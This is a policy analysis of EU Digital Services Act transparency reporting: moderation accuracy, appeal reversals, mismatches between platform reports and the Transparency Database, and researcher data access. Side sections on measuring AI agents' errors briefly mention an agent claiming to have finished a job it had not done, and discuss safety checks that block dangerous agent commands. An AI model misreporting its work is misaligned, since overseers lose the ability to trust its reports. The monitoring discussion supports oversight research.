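The breakdown by language matters because an overall figure can hide poor results in languages with few speakers. Google reported that its automated moderation of Google Maps was right 93% of the time in English but only 76% in Irish and 72% in Maltese. The error rate in Maltese was four times the rate in English. The 95% confidence intervals for English (87% to 96%) and Maltese (64% to 79%) do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

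Google produced these figures by having people review a random sample of users' contributions and treating the reviewers' verdicts as correct. The width of the intervals suggests that it sampled fewer than 200 items per language, which a company of Google's size can easily afford.

Few platforms gave such figures in the standard template. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. The study describes LinkedIn's figures as broken down by language in one place and by country in another, so it is unclear from the study which LinkedIn used.

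Some of these platforms had a reason. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of content, so it used countries instead. Pinterest consists largely of images, and the template excludes an item from the language figures if neither its speech nor its text caused the problem. But countries are a poor substitute for languages. Figures for Belgium would mix Dutch, French and German, and those for Ireland would mostly cover English.

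### Complaints and reversals

Users' complaints are a second sign of error, and they do not depend on the platform testing its own software. The template requires platforms to report how many complaints they received and how many led them to uphold, partly reverse or fully reverse a decision. In its first two years, the DSA led platforms to reverse almost 50 million decisions on users' content or accounts, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

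The same complaint data can suggest a low or high error rate, depending on whether overturned decisions are counted as a share of all actions or of appeals. On Google Shopping, users appealed fewer than 0.07% of automated actions in the first half of 2025, and Google overturned fewer than 0.05% of all actions, but it overturned 71% of the appeals it closed. The true error rate probably lies between these percentages, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, but many with a good case never appeal. If 1% of the decisions that nobody appealed were wrong, undiscovered mistakes would outnumber overturned decisions by about 20 to 1.

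Google's figures also show that people rarely contest decisions to leave content online. The complaints in this table concern decisions by both people and software.

| Google service, January to June 2025 | Complaints against a restriction | Complaints that Google did not act | Share reversed, of complaints decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 2,162,365 | 5,689 | 61% |
| Play | 32,596 | 154 | 29% |
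| YouTube | 483,750 | 5,782 | 56% |
| Advertisements on YouTube | 1,710,137 | 6,335 | 36% |

On each service, about 1% of complaints or fewer were about content that Google had left alone. A user whose video is removed has an obvious reason to complain, but someone who lost money to a scam video may not know that YouTube should have removed it. The complaints system is also mainly for people who had already reported the content. Complaints therefore provide some evidence about false positives but very little about false negatives. The violative view rate is a better measure of what a platform missed, because reviewers look at content that nobody has complained about.

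A high reversal rate can also be a sign that the complaints system works. Most of YouTube's reversals concerned restrictions on payments, and Google says it expects this because it encourages creators to appeal if they think its systems made a mistake. Decisions can also change because the user supplied new information. A platform that made appeals harder would receive fewer complaints and report fewer reversals, even if its software did not improve.

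Users may also lack the information they need to complain effectively about a mistaken decision. GFF, a German civil rights organisation, argues in a complaint about YouTube that it is often unclear why a platform suspended an account or which rule a post broke.

Reversals can still be a useful check on platforms' own figures. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.36 million after further review, equal to 4.8% of the number removed, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. In the EU, TikTok reported a precision of 0.976, which implies that 2.4% of automated actions were wrong. The two percentages cover different places and periods, and the first includes removals by people, so they may both be right. But reinstatements miss every mistake that nobody discovered, so one would expect the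 first percentage to be lower than the second.

Users who remain dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body. These bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved in one period, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, but they had reviewed only a little over 1,800 cases. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, called such bodies "Europe's best-kept-secret". In the same article, YouTube said it could not share users' data with the centre because the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. Some rulings against a platform may therefore reflect missing evidence more than a mistake by the platform.

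### Why agents' errors are harder to define

The template's three measures fit one part of an agent product well, the check that decides whether an action may go ahead. The check allows or blocks a command much as moderation software leaves or removes a post, and experts can later judge whether the command was dangerous. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, an AI check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, which is a recall of 0.89. Calculating precision would also require the number of harmless commands the check blocked. Accuracy would be as uninformative as in the YouTube example, because if one command in 10,000 is dangerous, a check that allows everything is 99.99% accurate.

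The agent's own work often has no agreed right answer. A moderator compares a post with a written rule, but the online shop's agent in the earlier example could write many acceptable emails about a late order. The shop owner might want it to offer a refund only as a last resort, while the customer would prefer one immediately. Judges would probably agree more often on narrower questions, such as whether the agent paid the wrong amount or claimed to have finished a job it had not done. A report could give an error rate for each of these without scoring the quality of emails.

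Even with an agreed definition of an error, the error rate depends on whether the provider counts tool calls or sessions. Suppose each call has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and mistakes are independent. About 18% of 200-call sessions would then contain at least one mistake, so the provider could truthfully report that 0.1% of calls or 18% of sessions went wrong. In practice, mistakes are often connected. If the agent misreads one order record and sends three wrong emails as a result, the provider has to decide whether to count one error or four.

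People also discover some errors long after a report is due. A user usually notices a removed post quickly, but a flaw in code that an agent wrote may do no harm until a year later. A report published two months after the period ends would count that code as correct. A rule for agents could require providers to update the error count for each past period, much as insurers revise their estimates when late claims arrive. Readers would need to compare counts made the same length of time after each period ended, because the newest period would nearly always look best while its errors were still being found.

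Complaints would also work less well for agents because the person affected may not know that an agent acted. The DSA requires platforms to tell users about a restriction and how to contest it, but a customer who receives a wrong email from the shop may assume that a person wrote it and complain only to the shop, if at all. The owner might then fix the problem without telling the agent's provider, whose report would show no complaint. A duty to tell people when an agent has made a decision that significantly affects them, such as rejecting a job application, would be more practical than notifying them of every tool call.

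### Possible substitutes

Four other measures could show how often agents make mistakes. Each would miss some errors, and each could improve without the agent getting better.

| Measure | Errors it would miss | How it could improve without fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that someone later undid | Irreversible ones, such as sending a wrong email | The provider makes undoing harder |
| Corrections by users | Those the user does not notice | Users pay less attention |
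| Incident counts | Minor or undetected ones | The provider defines incidents more narrowly |
| Audited samples | Rare ones and those that appear late | The auditors become more lenient |

Undone actions would be easiest to count in programming, where a project's history records when someone restores an earlier version. But people also undo work because they change their minds. A provider could ask users why they undid something, though many would probably skip the question.

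Corrections are hard to interpret because they depend on the user as well as the agent. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users do, so a provider that counted every interruption as an error would report a higher error rate as its users gained experience.

Incident counts would draw attention to serious harm, but readers would also need the total number of decisions to interpret them. Ten wrong payments are alarming among a thousand but much less so among ten million. A count of zero could mean that the company had no incidents or that it failed to record them. Google once reported that Maps had received no notices about child sexual abuse or exploitation. It later corrected the number to 107 and blamed an error in how it had implemented its reporting.

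An audited sample is the only one of the four that estimates an error rate directly. People would judge a random selection of actions, as they do for Google Maps, and would find mistakes that nobody had complained about. The sample could be improved by adapting YouTube's method for the violative view rate. YouTube samples views instead of videos, so a video that a million people watched is far more likely to come up than one that ten people watched. Auditors of agents could make a payment's chance of selection proportional to its amount, or a message's chance proportional to its number of recipients.

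The auditors would have to see what the agent did, which some customers' contracts or privacy rules might prevent. They would also need enough context to judge it, such as the shop's policy when the agent issues a refund. Having two people independently judge some of the same actions would show how much the error rate depends on who is judging. Auditors hired by the provider might have an incentive to be lenient.

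An audited sample could also show how many mistakes the cheaper measures miss. Suppose auditors found that 2% of an agent's refunds were wrong, while shop owners had reversed 0.05% of all refunds as mistakes. Reversals would then catch only one wrong refund in 40. The provider could repeat the audit occasionally and use the number of reversals to track changes between audits, as long as undoing a refund had not become easier or harder.

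## How consistent the platforms' figures have been

Anyone can compare the totals in a platform's transparency report with the sum of its records in the Transparency Database, and at several of the largest platforms the two differ widely.

Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* that both sets of figures come from the platform itself, so comparing them tests only whether its account is consistent. Matching figures could still be wrong, because the comparison would not reveal decisions that the platform left out of both. A mismatch is more informative, because it means that either one figure is wrong or the two measure different things.

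### Before the standard template

The earliest study, *How transparent are transparency reports?* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2023), used only one set of figures because the database did not exist yet. Urman and Makhortykh checked 13 voluntary reports from ten companies against the numbers that companies should publish under the second version of the Santa Clara Principles. They began with the latest reports available in November 2021 and added newer ones up to August 2022.

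Of the 13 reports, only Snapchat's fully reported how many posts and accounts the company had acted against, by country and type of violation. None gave complete figures on appeals or stated how many user complaints about content came from bots. Companies disclosed more about governments' demands than about their own decisions. Google came closest to the Principles on government demands, but did not break its figures down by product. Six reports had no machine-readable data file.

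Urman and Makhortykh measured what companies disclosed, not whether the numbers were right. The Principles were aspirational, and no law required the companies to meet them. Urman and Makhortykh's main recommendations included a standard, machine-readable format set by law, and the EU has since introduced one.

For *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353.12 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024. They then compared these records with the corresponding figures in each platform's latest DSA report. Because the reports had no common format, the researchers had to find the figures by hand and could not make every comparison for every platform.

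X had the most inconsistencies. In its report, it declared 2.05 million actions over 54 days, or about 38,000 a day, but it submitted only 466,400 records in the 100 days, or fewer than 5,000 a day. The two periods overlap by less than four weeks, so some of the difference may reflect a real change. Article 17 of the DSA may also help explain the difference, because it requires no statement of reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is roughly spam. X attributed 1.89 million of its reported actions to spam and platform manipulation.

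Neither reason explains why the two sources differ so much in content. Violent speech was the most common ground for acting on a post in X's report, but 99.8% of the decisions in X's records concerned synthetic media (such as content made with AI). Most of these decisions were about pornography or sexualised content.

Other mistakes were more mundane. Snapchat named a trusted flagger as the source of a few hundred decisions before any authority had appointed one, apparently because it had an internal programme with the same name and confused the two. YouTube filled in the keyword for 83% of its records, but the keyword was always "other", because YouTube had not finished matching its own categories to the database's. None of the eight platforms recorded any restrictions on payments, although YouTube routinely cuts off creators' advertising income.

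Kaushal and colleagues examined a ten-day sample ending on 28 November 2023 to see whether the records explained the decisions. In 99.8% of cases, the platform cited its own terms of service instead of a law. Platforms have up to 5,000 characters to describe the facts behind each decision, but Google Shopping used one standard text in 99.5% of its records. TikTok used a single sentence in 98.5% of its records, saying it had acted after its own investigation. The database's software accepts such records, but readers can't learn from them why a particular post was removed.

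Kaushal and colleagues found that, for content posted since the database's launch, platforms took an average of 9.6 days after a decision to submit a record. They also found that platforms acted on this content an average of 3.9 days after it was posted, compared with 458 days for older content, and suggested that moderation might have become faster. Most of that difference is probably due to the sample ending 64 days after the launch. No newer post could have waited longer than that for a decision, while an older one could have been online for years.

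### Own-initiative decisions after the template

In May 2026, Trujillo and colleagues published the first systematic test of reports in the standard format, using those for the second half of 2025. They added up the eight platforms' records in each group of decisions and compared each total with the matching figure in the report.

The main comparison covers own-initiative measures based on the platforms' terms, for which the two counts should in principle be the same. Trujillo and colleagues express the gap as a logarithm:

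gap = ln(number in the report / number in the database)

The result is 0 if the counts agree, positive if the report has more decisions and negative if the database has more. A gap of 2.3 means one count is ten times the other. The table gives the plain ratio, which is easier to read.

| Platform | Database | Report | Report ÷ database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 0.93 |
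| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 1.05 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 1.09 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 29 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 179 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 million | 48.25 million | 0.99 |
| X | None | 20.87 million | – |

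Combined totals would hide most of the variation between platforms. Across all eight, the reports contain 27% more decisions than the database, which might look like a moderate error. More than half of that difference comes from TikTok, whose two counts are 90 million decisions apart even though their ratio is modest. Facebook's counts match closely in relative terms but still have an unexplained difference of 12 million decisions.

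YouTube's two rows show that a company's figures can be consistent for one part of its business but not another. The counts for advertisements in the database and the report nearly match, but for videos, comments and other user content, the database contains fewer than 1% of the decisions in the report. About 94% of YouTube's records in the database are own-initiative decisions about advertisements, so a researcher using only the database would learn mostly about how YouTube moderates advertisements.

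The exemption for spam could explain part of the gap at YouTube, LinkedIn and Snapchat, if their reports include measures against spam. It cannot explain the gap at Facebook, where the database has more decisions than the report. Timing is another possible cause, because the records sent between July and December do not exactly match the decisions taken in those months. At TikTok, however, the typical delay of about 18 days, a tenth of the period, seems too short to explain why more than a third of the decisions in its report are missing from the database.

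### Decisions that followed a notice

Decisions prompted by a notice should be easier to count, since each begins with a message from outside the platform. The DSA distinguishes between notices sent by trusted flaggers and those sent by anyone else under Article 16. Trujillo and colleagues compared both kinds.

| Platform | Article 16: database | Article 16: report | Trusted flaggers: database | Trusted flaggers: report |
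|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 | 809 | 1,116 |
| Instagram | 81,599 | 89,275 | 208 | 476 |
| LinkedIn | 24,570 | 484 | None | None |
| Pinterest | 335 | 1,362 | None | 362 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 | 390 | 407 |
| TikTok | 59,412 | 95,993 | 163 | 120 |
| X | None | 388,095 | None | 922 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 | 1 | 84 |

Snapchat's database count is almost 600 times the count in its report. About 72% of its database records list an Article 16 notice as the source, yet in its report Snapchat attributes nearly all its activity to its own initiative. Snapchat's database system may record every in-app complaint as an Article 16 notice, while the people who compile its report count only formal notices of illegal content. This is a guess, but it would fit the earlier mix-up over trusted flaggers and help explain why Snapchat has too few own-initiative decisions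 in the database and too many notice-based ones.

X's figures are missing because of how it labelled its records. All the records it sent to the database were of decisions that followed notices, but X did not specify what kind of notice, so a search for its Article 16 decisions finds nothing.

The trusted flagger counts do not match at any of the seven platforms that reported any, and only Snapchat's come close. The volume of moderation cannot be the reason, because these counts are small enough for a platform's staff to check one by one.

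### Late records

The DSA requires platforms to send their records to the database "without undue delay" but does not define the phrase. LinkedIn and Snapchat usually sent theirs on the day of the decision, and YouTube a day later. X was the slowest, with a median delay of 30.9 days, followed by TikTok with 17.6 days. These figures are medians of daily averages, so individual records may have taken much longer.

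Some platforms also temporarily stopped submitting records. Trujillo and colleagues found 36 days without any records from TikTok and a 16-day gap at Pinterest, which caught up the following week. X sent a handful of records on only four of the first 56 days and submitted the backlog over the following months. Counting X's records by arrival date would wrongly suggest that it had almost stopped acting on illegal content in July. Counting by decision date avoids this error, but only after the late records have arrived.

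X and TikTok had been much faster in 2023. According to *The DSA Transparency Database*, X started late but, after catching up, submitted on the day of the decision. TikTok also submitted the same day at first, but its average delay had risen to as much as eight days by the end of the study.

### More users than people

Under the DSA, the figures on monthly users in each member state cover all people and businesses that post content or are exposed to it. Platforms should count someone who uses both the app and the website only once, and should exclude bots.

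YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million inhabitants. To be generous, Trujillo and colleagues added 8.5 million enterprises and 2 million monthly foreign tourists to the population, but YouTube's figure was still 1.65 times the total. They also found suspiciously high figures for some countries at Instagram and X.

Google had written that the number of users should generally not exceed a country's people and active enterprises combined. It attributed possible overcounting to privacy protections that limit how far it can track a person across devices. But the published figures are for signed-in users, whom Google should be able to recognise on each device. The explanation would make sense for people who watch without an account, since one person's phone, laptop and television could be counted as three viewers.

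The error does not change YouTube's legal status, since its reported 479 million EU users are more than ten times the threshold of 45 million for a very large platform. A similar error could matter for a smaller service. LinkedIn reported 55.2 million users, which is roughly what a service with 45 million would report if it overcounted by about 23%. The heavier duties depend on the user count, as does any comparison of decisions per user.

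### The quality scores

Trujillo and colleagues summarised their findings by scoring each platform from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). They judged the database records on timeliness, consistency and completeness, and the reports on formatting, consistency and completeness. For the overall scores, they gave completeness a weight of 3, timeliness and consistency 2 each, and formatting 1. They reasoned that a researcher can repair a badly formatted file but cannot recover information the platform never supplied.

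| Platform | Database score | Report score |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4.29 | 4.67 |
| Instagram | 4.29 | 4.67 |
| LinkedIn | 4.29 | 3.67 |
| Snapchat | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| YouTube | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| TikTok | 3.57 | 4.00 |
| Pinterest | 3.43 | 4.17 |
| X | 1.00 | 4.67 |

X has the worst possible score for its records and shares the best score for its report. Trujillo and colleagues see this as the most prominent sign that separate teams produce the two. X would look like one of the most transparent platforms in the EU if the DSA required only reports, while its records alone would suggest that it does very little moderation and does it by hand.

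Trujillo and colleagues acknowledge that the scores involve judgement, and some are hard to reconcile with the evidence. Snapchat's report received full marks for consistency, although its counts differ from those in the database by factors of 29 and almost 600. X's report received full marks for completeness with accuracy figures for seven languages, while LinkedIn's received a 4 with figures for 22. Small differences between scores also depend on how the criteria are weighted. With equal weights, Snapchat's report would tie for first place, and TikTok would no longer lead Pinterest in the database scores. X's database score would be the same under any weighting because it received a 1 on every criterion.

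The study covers only eight of the largest social media companies. Smaller platforms have fewer staff for reporting, and shops and app stores moderate different things, so the scores may not represent either group.

### Why the format improved more than the meaning

The template has made the files much easier to use, and the remaining formatting errors are a nuisance but rarely mislead anyone for long. TikTok's table of moderators used country codes instead of language codes for seven of its 24 languages, such as "ie" for Ireland instead of "ga" for Irish. X listed slightly more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. YouTube split its advertisements into separate files. A careful reader can spot each of these problems in the file itself and often fix it.

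Differences of meaning are harder to see because a number looks the same whichever definition produced it. The eight platforms treat illegal content that they find themselves in several ways:

- Facebook and Instagram report some of these decisions as based on the law.
- LinkedIn and Pinterest count content that breaks both the law and their terms only under their terms.
- Snapchat does the same, but marks in the database that 28.9% of its decisions based on its terms also involved illegal content.
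- TikTok states that it bases all its own-initiative decisions on its terms, yet it submitted over 100 records based on the law.
- X states that it takes no such measures on grounds of illegality.

A table of illegal content found by each platform would mostly show how the platforms classify their decisions. The staffing figures are also inconsistent. Meta reported all its moderators as proficient in English, while YouTube listed 6,024 moderators under no particular language and did not explain what they do. The label "synthetic media" may be the oddest case. X applied it to nearly all its records and TikTok to none. Read literally, the records would suggest that AI-generated content is X's main problem and that TikTok has never had to remove any.

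The European Commission could standardise the format of the reports by prescribing it. A company can produce a file with the right columns however it organises its work, and its engineers can build the file once and reuse it. The meaning of the figures, however, depends on systems that each platform designed years earlier for its own purposes. Someone has to match the platform's internal labels to the template's categories, and if a category is loosely defined, two people can match them differently, even within one company.

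No study has applied the same test before and after the template was introduced, so the claim that the template helped more with format than with meaning rests on separate findings. But the old disagreements over meaning clearly remain, and some may have grown. *The DSA Transparency Database* rated Pinterest the most consistent of the eight platforms in 2023. Two years later, Pinterest had the widest gap between its two figures for automated decisions.

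### Proposed repairs

Trujillo and colleagues propose three changes to the reports. The first is clearer definitions, above all for automated moderation. An explanatory note for the DSA's database called a decision fully automated if no human intervened in the "decision-process", but did not say where that process begins or ends. *The DSA Transparency Database*, an earlier paper by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, suggested calling a decision fully automated if no person flagged or reviewed that particular post or account, even if people helped to train the software. Under this rule, a platform could no longer call a decision partly automated merely because its staff check the software's general accuracy.

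The second proposal would let platforms extend the template under set conditions. The template had no place for accuracy figures by country or for YouTube's separate files on advertisements, so the platforms improvised. With an official extension, they would have to label the alternative and describe it in a standard way. Platforms might use the extension whenever the required figure is inconvenient, but the Commission could limit this by making them explain why they cannot also supply the required figure.

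Automatic validation, the third proposal, would test each file before publication. Trujillo and colleagues also propose registering a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that readers could check that they have the version the platform submitted. Validation would have caught TikTok's country codes and X's surplus of English speakers, but not Snapchat's 2,961 decisions, because that figure is a valid whole number.

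To catch that error, the software would have to check the report against the database. Tessa and colleagues describe a program that would add up the records matching each total's period, type of content and category, and flag any discrepancy. Platforms could run this check themselves before publishing. A second check would compare the records with the content a platform actually moderated, which requires access to its internal data.

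Clearer definitions seem the most important of these repairs, because the other two depend on them. A program can detect that two counts differ, but not which is right if the rules allow both. Changing the definitions would, however, make new figures no longer directly comparable with earlier ones. If platforms reported one period's figures under both the old and new definitions, readers could see how much of a change came from the wording alone.

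### The second round and the Commission's response

Platforms' reports for January to June 2026 were due by the end of August. By early December 2026, no study comparing them with the database had been found, nor had any public reply from the eight platforms to the May findings. News coverage has picked out individual figures. For example, *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Apple had 687 moderators for 153 million users in the EU and had reversed 8 of 370 account terminations on appeal. Such figures cannot show whether the platforms' reports now match their database records more closely. That would require repeating the comparison with the new files, which should take less work now that the method exists.

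On 2 December 2026, the European Commission met very large platforms, search engines and national Digital Services Coordinators to discuss both forms of reporting. According to the Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*, published the next day, the meeting covered the format of the reports, the category labels, data quality and inconsistencies in how platforms apply the two instruments. The participants said they were willing to cooperate so that platforms publish the most accurate data possible.

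In February the European Commission presented comparisons between platforms as easy, but it now writes that the data "must be complete, accurate and comparable" and calls monitoring a priority. In its account of the workshop, the Commission does not name any platform or announce new definitions or a deadline for corrections.

### Two counts of what agents do

A regulator writing a rule for AI agents could avoid some of these problems by testing its definitions before requiring any figures. The Commission consulted on the database in 2023, and 48 organisations and other stakeholders took part, including six very large platforms. But a consultation collects opinions about a form and does not show whether people would fill it in the same way. To test that, a regulator could give several agent providers the same 100 recorded sessions and ask each to complete the draft form. If one provider counted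 40 actions as reviewed by a person and another counted 400, the definition would need more work.

Such a trial would take much less work than producing years of figures that nobody can compare. It would reveal ambiguous terms but not carelessness, since providers would probably take more trouble over a test than over a routine report. The regulator would also have to repeat it when agents gained new abilities that the form did not cover.

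The second safeguard is two independent counts of the same events. A platform's two counts are only partly independent, because both come from the same company and may rely on the same logs. Counts of agent activity can be more independent, because the companies whose systems agents act on often keep their own records. For example, when an online shop's agent issues refunds, the agent's provider can count the tool calls and the payment company can count the refunds.

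Suppose the provider reports 10,000 refunds in six months and the payment company reports 9,400. The provider may have counted 600 failed attempts. If the form requires completed refunds, the provider has made an error it can correct, but if it requires only "payment actions", both figures are defensible and comparing them reveals little. The payment company would also need to know which refunds agents made, so agents would have to identify themselves.

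An outside count would be much less useful for checking figures on human review. The payment company can see that a refund went through but not whether the shop's owner approved it or read anything first. Comparing two counts could therefore confirm how many refunds an agent made, but the reported share that a person reviewed would still depend on the records of the provider and its customer.

Collecting and reconciling two sets of figures would take time, particularly for small firms, so a rule might require it only for payments and other consequential actions. Even then, matching totals could hide errors that cancel out, such as 200 refunds missing from the provider's log and 200 others counted twice. Checking a sample of refunds from the payment company's list against the log would help to find these errors. A sample taken from the log itself would not include any refunds that the log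 had left out.

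## Researcher access to data that is not public

Comparing a platform's two sets of totals can show that one of them is wrong, but not whether the platform was right to remove a particular post. Totals also don't show how many people saw a scam before software removed it, or whether the platform's own recommendations had spread it. Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers study such questions by requiring very large platforms and search engines to share the underlying data.

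Published figures on AI agents leave similar gaps. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 study did not report how many irreversible actions involved a person. Only Anthropic has the records needed to work this out.

### Public data and internal data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on a platform, such as public posts. Researchers apply to the platform, which decides whether to give them access, for example through an API.

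Under Article 40(4), researchers can apply to a Digital Services Coordinator for access to data that is not public. The Coordinator decides whether they qualify and, if they do, tells the platform what to share. The DSA calls researchers who qualify vetted researchers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, sets the rules for this procedure.

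The delegated act gives examples of data researchers might request, including records of what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, and archives of moderated content, which the Transparency Database leaves out. Researchers can also ask for the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows different versions of a feature to different groups of users. These tests may be the best available evidence of a feature's effects.

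Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms exploit this by reading the word narrowly, to mean ready-made sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. On that reading, a researcher could not ask for the written guidelines that moderators follow.

Both kinds of access are only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, though vetted researchers may also study how well platforms reduce those risks. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list four groups of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections or public security; and harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors or people's well-being. CELE's *Data Access for Researchers* considers this restriction the scheme's greatest limitation.

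### From application to publication

A researcher first opens an account on the European Commission's data access portal and looks at the platform's data catalogue. Every very large platform must publish one, describing data it holds, how the data are organised and how it suggests sharing them. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may request data it does not mention.

Each application covers one platform. Researchers in the EU can send it to the coordinator in their own country or the one in the platform's home country, but the latter always makes the decision. That coordinator is often Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services at the time of its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

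Applicants have to meet seven conditions, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a guide to the process. They must show that:

- they belong to a research organisation, which may be a civil society group that does scientific research
- they are independent of commercial interests
- they have disclosed the project's funding
- they can keep the data secure and confidential
- the data and time frames they request are necessary and proportionate
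- the research concerns systemic risks or the measures against them
- they will publish the results free of charge.

Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, and disclosing such an interest is not enough. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* also tells them to consider first whether public data would do. If they want internal data that they could get elsewhere, they must explain why the other source is inadequate, for instance because it is unreliable. Applications for personal data need a legal basis under the GDPR.

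If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the access method, and the start and end dates of access. The coordinator also publishes a summary on the portal.

The platform can ask the coordinator to amend the request on the grounds that it does not have access to the data, or that sharing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The coordinator then considers how likely and how severe the harm would be, and whether the access method already prevents it. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal, but they may justify stricter conditions.

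A platform that disagrees with the coordinator's decision can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and its decision stands if mediation fails.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days |
| Ask for an amendment | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on the amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
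| Agree on a mediator and begin | Both | 20 working days |
| Complete the mediation | Both | At most 40 working days |
| Confirm that researchers have access | Platform | 3 working days after access begins |

Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* says the amendment procedure can take at most 30 days. With mediation, a disputed application could take almost eight months. It could take longer, because the coordinator may extend the first deadline if it explains the delay, and the delegated act does not limit the extension.

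The access method depends on how sensitive the data are. A platform might send files, but for more sensitive data the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a closed computer system where researchers analyse the data but cannot take them away. The platform or a third party may run it. The operator must give each researcher a separate login, keep logs of their access and provide enough computing power for the project. Platforms must also supply codebooks and other explanations, and they may not forbid standard analytical tools unless the coordinator's request forbids them.

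Vetted researchers may use the data only for the approved project. They cannot share it with anyone outside the team, including peer reviewers, so reviewers cannot rerun the analysis. Adding a team member requires a new application. According to Mondaq, the Irish regulator can also end access if researchers no longer meet the conditions.

### What researchers have received so far

Researchers have had mixed results with public data. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, reported in 2024 that researchers still faced significant hurdles and that the European Commission had asked 17 very large platforms how they were complying. By March 2026, applicants' chances varied greatly between platforms, with X rejecting about three quarters of applications and TikTok approving about three quarters. These figures come from a talk by the DSA40 Collaboratory, a project that tracks applications,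 summarised in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026). The Collaboratory also reported that platforms rejected some applications for reasons the DSA does not allow and repeatedly provided incomplete data.

The European Commission described similar problems in its decision against X, which came with a €120 million fine. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* lists restrictive eligibility rules, delayed reviews and tight quotas. Marsh and Seiling (2026) discuss the fine in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

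Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers between March and May 2025, before vetted access began. Of the 27 who had used a platform's existing access programme, two received all the data they requested, 16 received part of it and nine received none. The 103 respondents who intended to apply for vetted access within a year planned 602 applications in total, 448 of them in the first six months.

Far fewer applications arrived than survey respondents had planned. Coordinators across the EU had received 49 by 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the procedure opened, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms, and the topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. The survey had spread through research networks, so it probably reached the people keenest to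 apply, and planning six applications takes little effort. But the work involved may also have put people off. Only 39% of respondents had access to a secure processing environment, 58% expected funding to be a barrier, and 43% worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying a very large platform.

One rejected application shows how demanding the procedure is. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team from two Dutch universities applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. Romania's 2024 presidential election had prompted them to propose a study of paid political content. Almost four months later, Coimisiún na Meán rejected the application because it failed five of the seven conditions. By elimination, it met only those on funding and research purpose, so it was not rejected over the "systemic risk" requirement.

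One failure was a formality, as the team's proof of employment was not in an official language of the authority deciding the application. More substantially, the team had not sufficiently justified the data and time frames it requested, shown that it could keep the data secure, or explained what it could publish without exposing personal data. Goanta and Iamnitchi do not blame the regulator. They conclude that researchers should treat an application as a legal procedure, not a grant proposal, and involve their universities' lawyers and security staff from the start. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40, so less experienced applicants may find applying even harder.

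*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a European Commission official said in May 2026 that no researcher had yet obtained access. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a keynote from 16 September in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said that coordinators had still approved no applications.

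Platforms receive a reasoned request only after an approval, so by then they had apparently received no such requests and delivered no data under Article 40(4). This fits an earlier statement in Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that the Irish regulator had not yet used its power to request data. No later approval was known by early December. Everything that follows an approval is therefore untested, including the platforms' objections, the mediation and the secure environments.

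### Parts of the procedure that would suit agents

An independent body that vets researchers would be useful for agents too. AI companies that chose their own researchers would have an incentive to pick friendly ones. The Irish survey also suggests that companies that control access often hand over only part of what researchers ask for.

Requiring researchers to state a purpose would also help, because it would limit the data to what the project needs. For example, a researcher studying whether users read approval prompts needs to know when each prompt appeared, when the user answered and what the answer was, but does not need the contents of the user's files.

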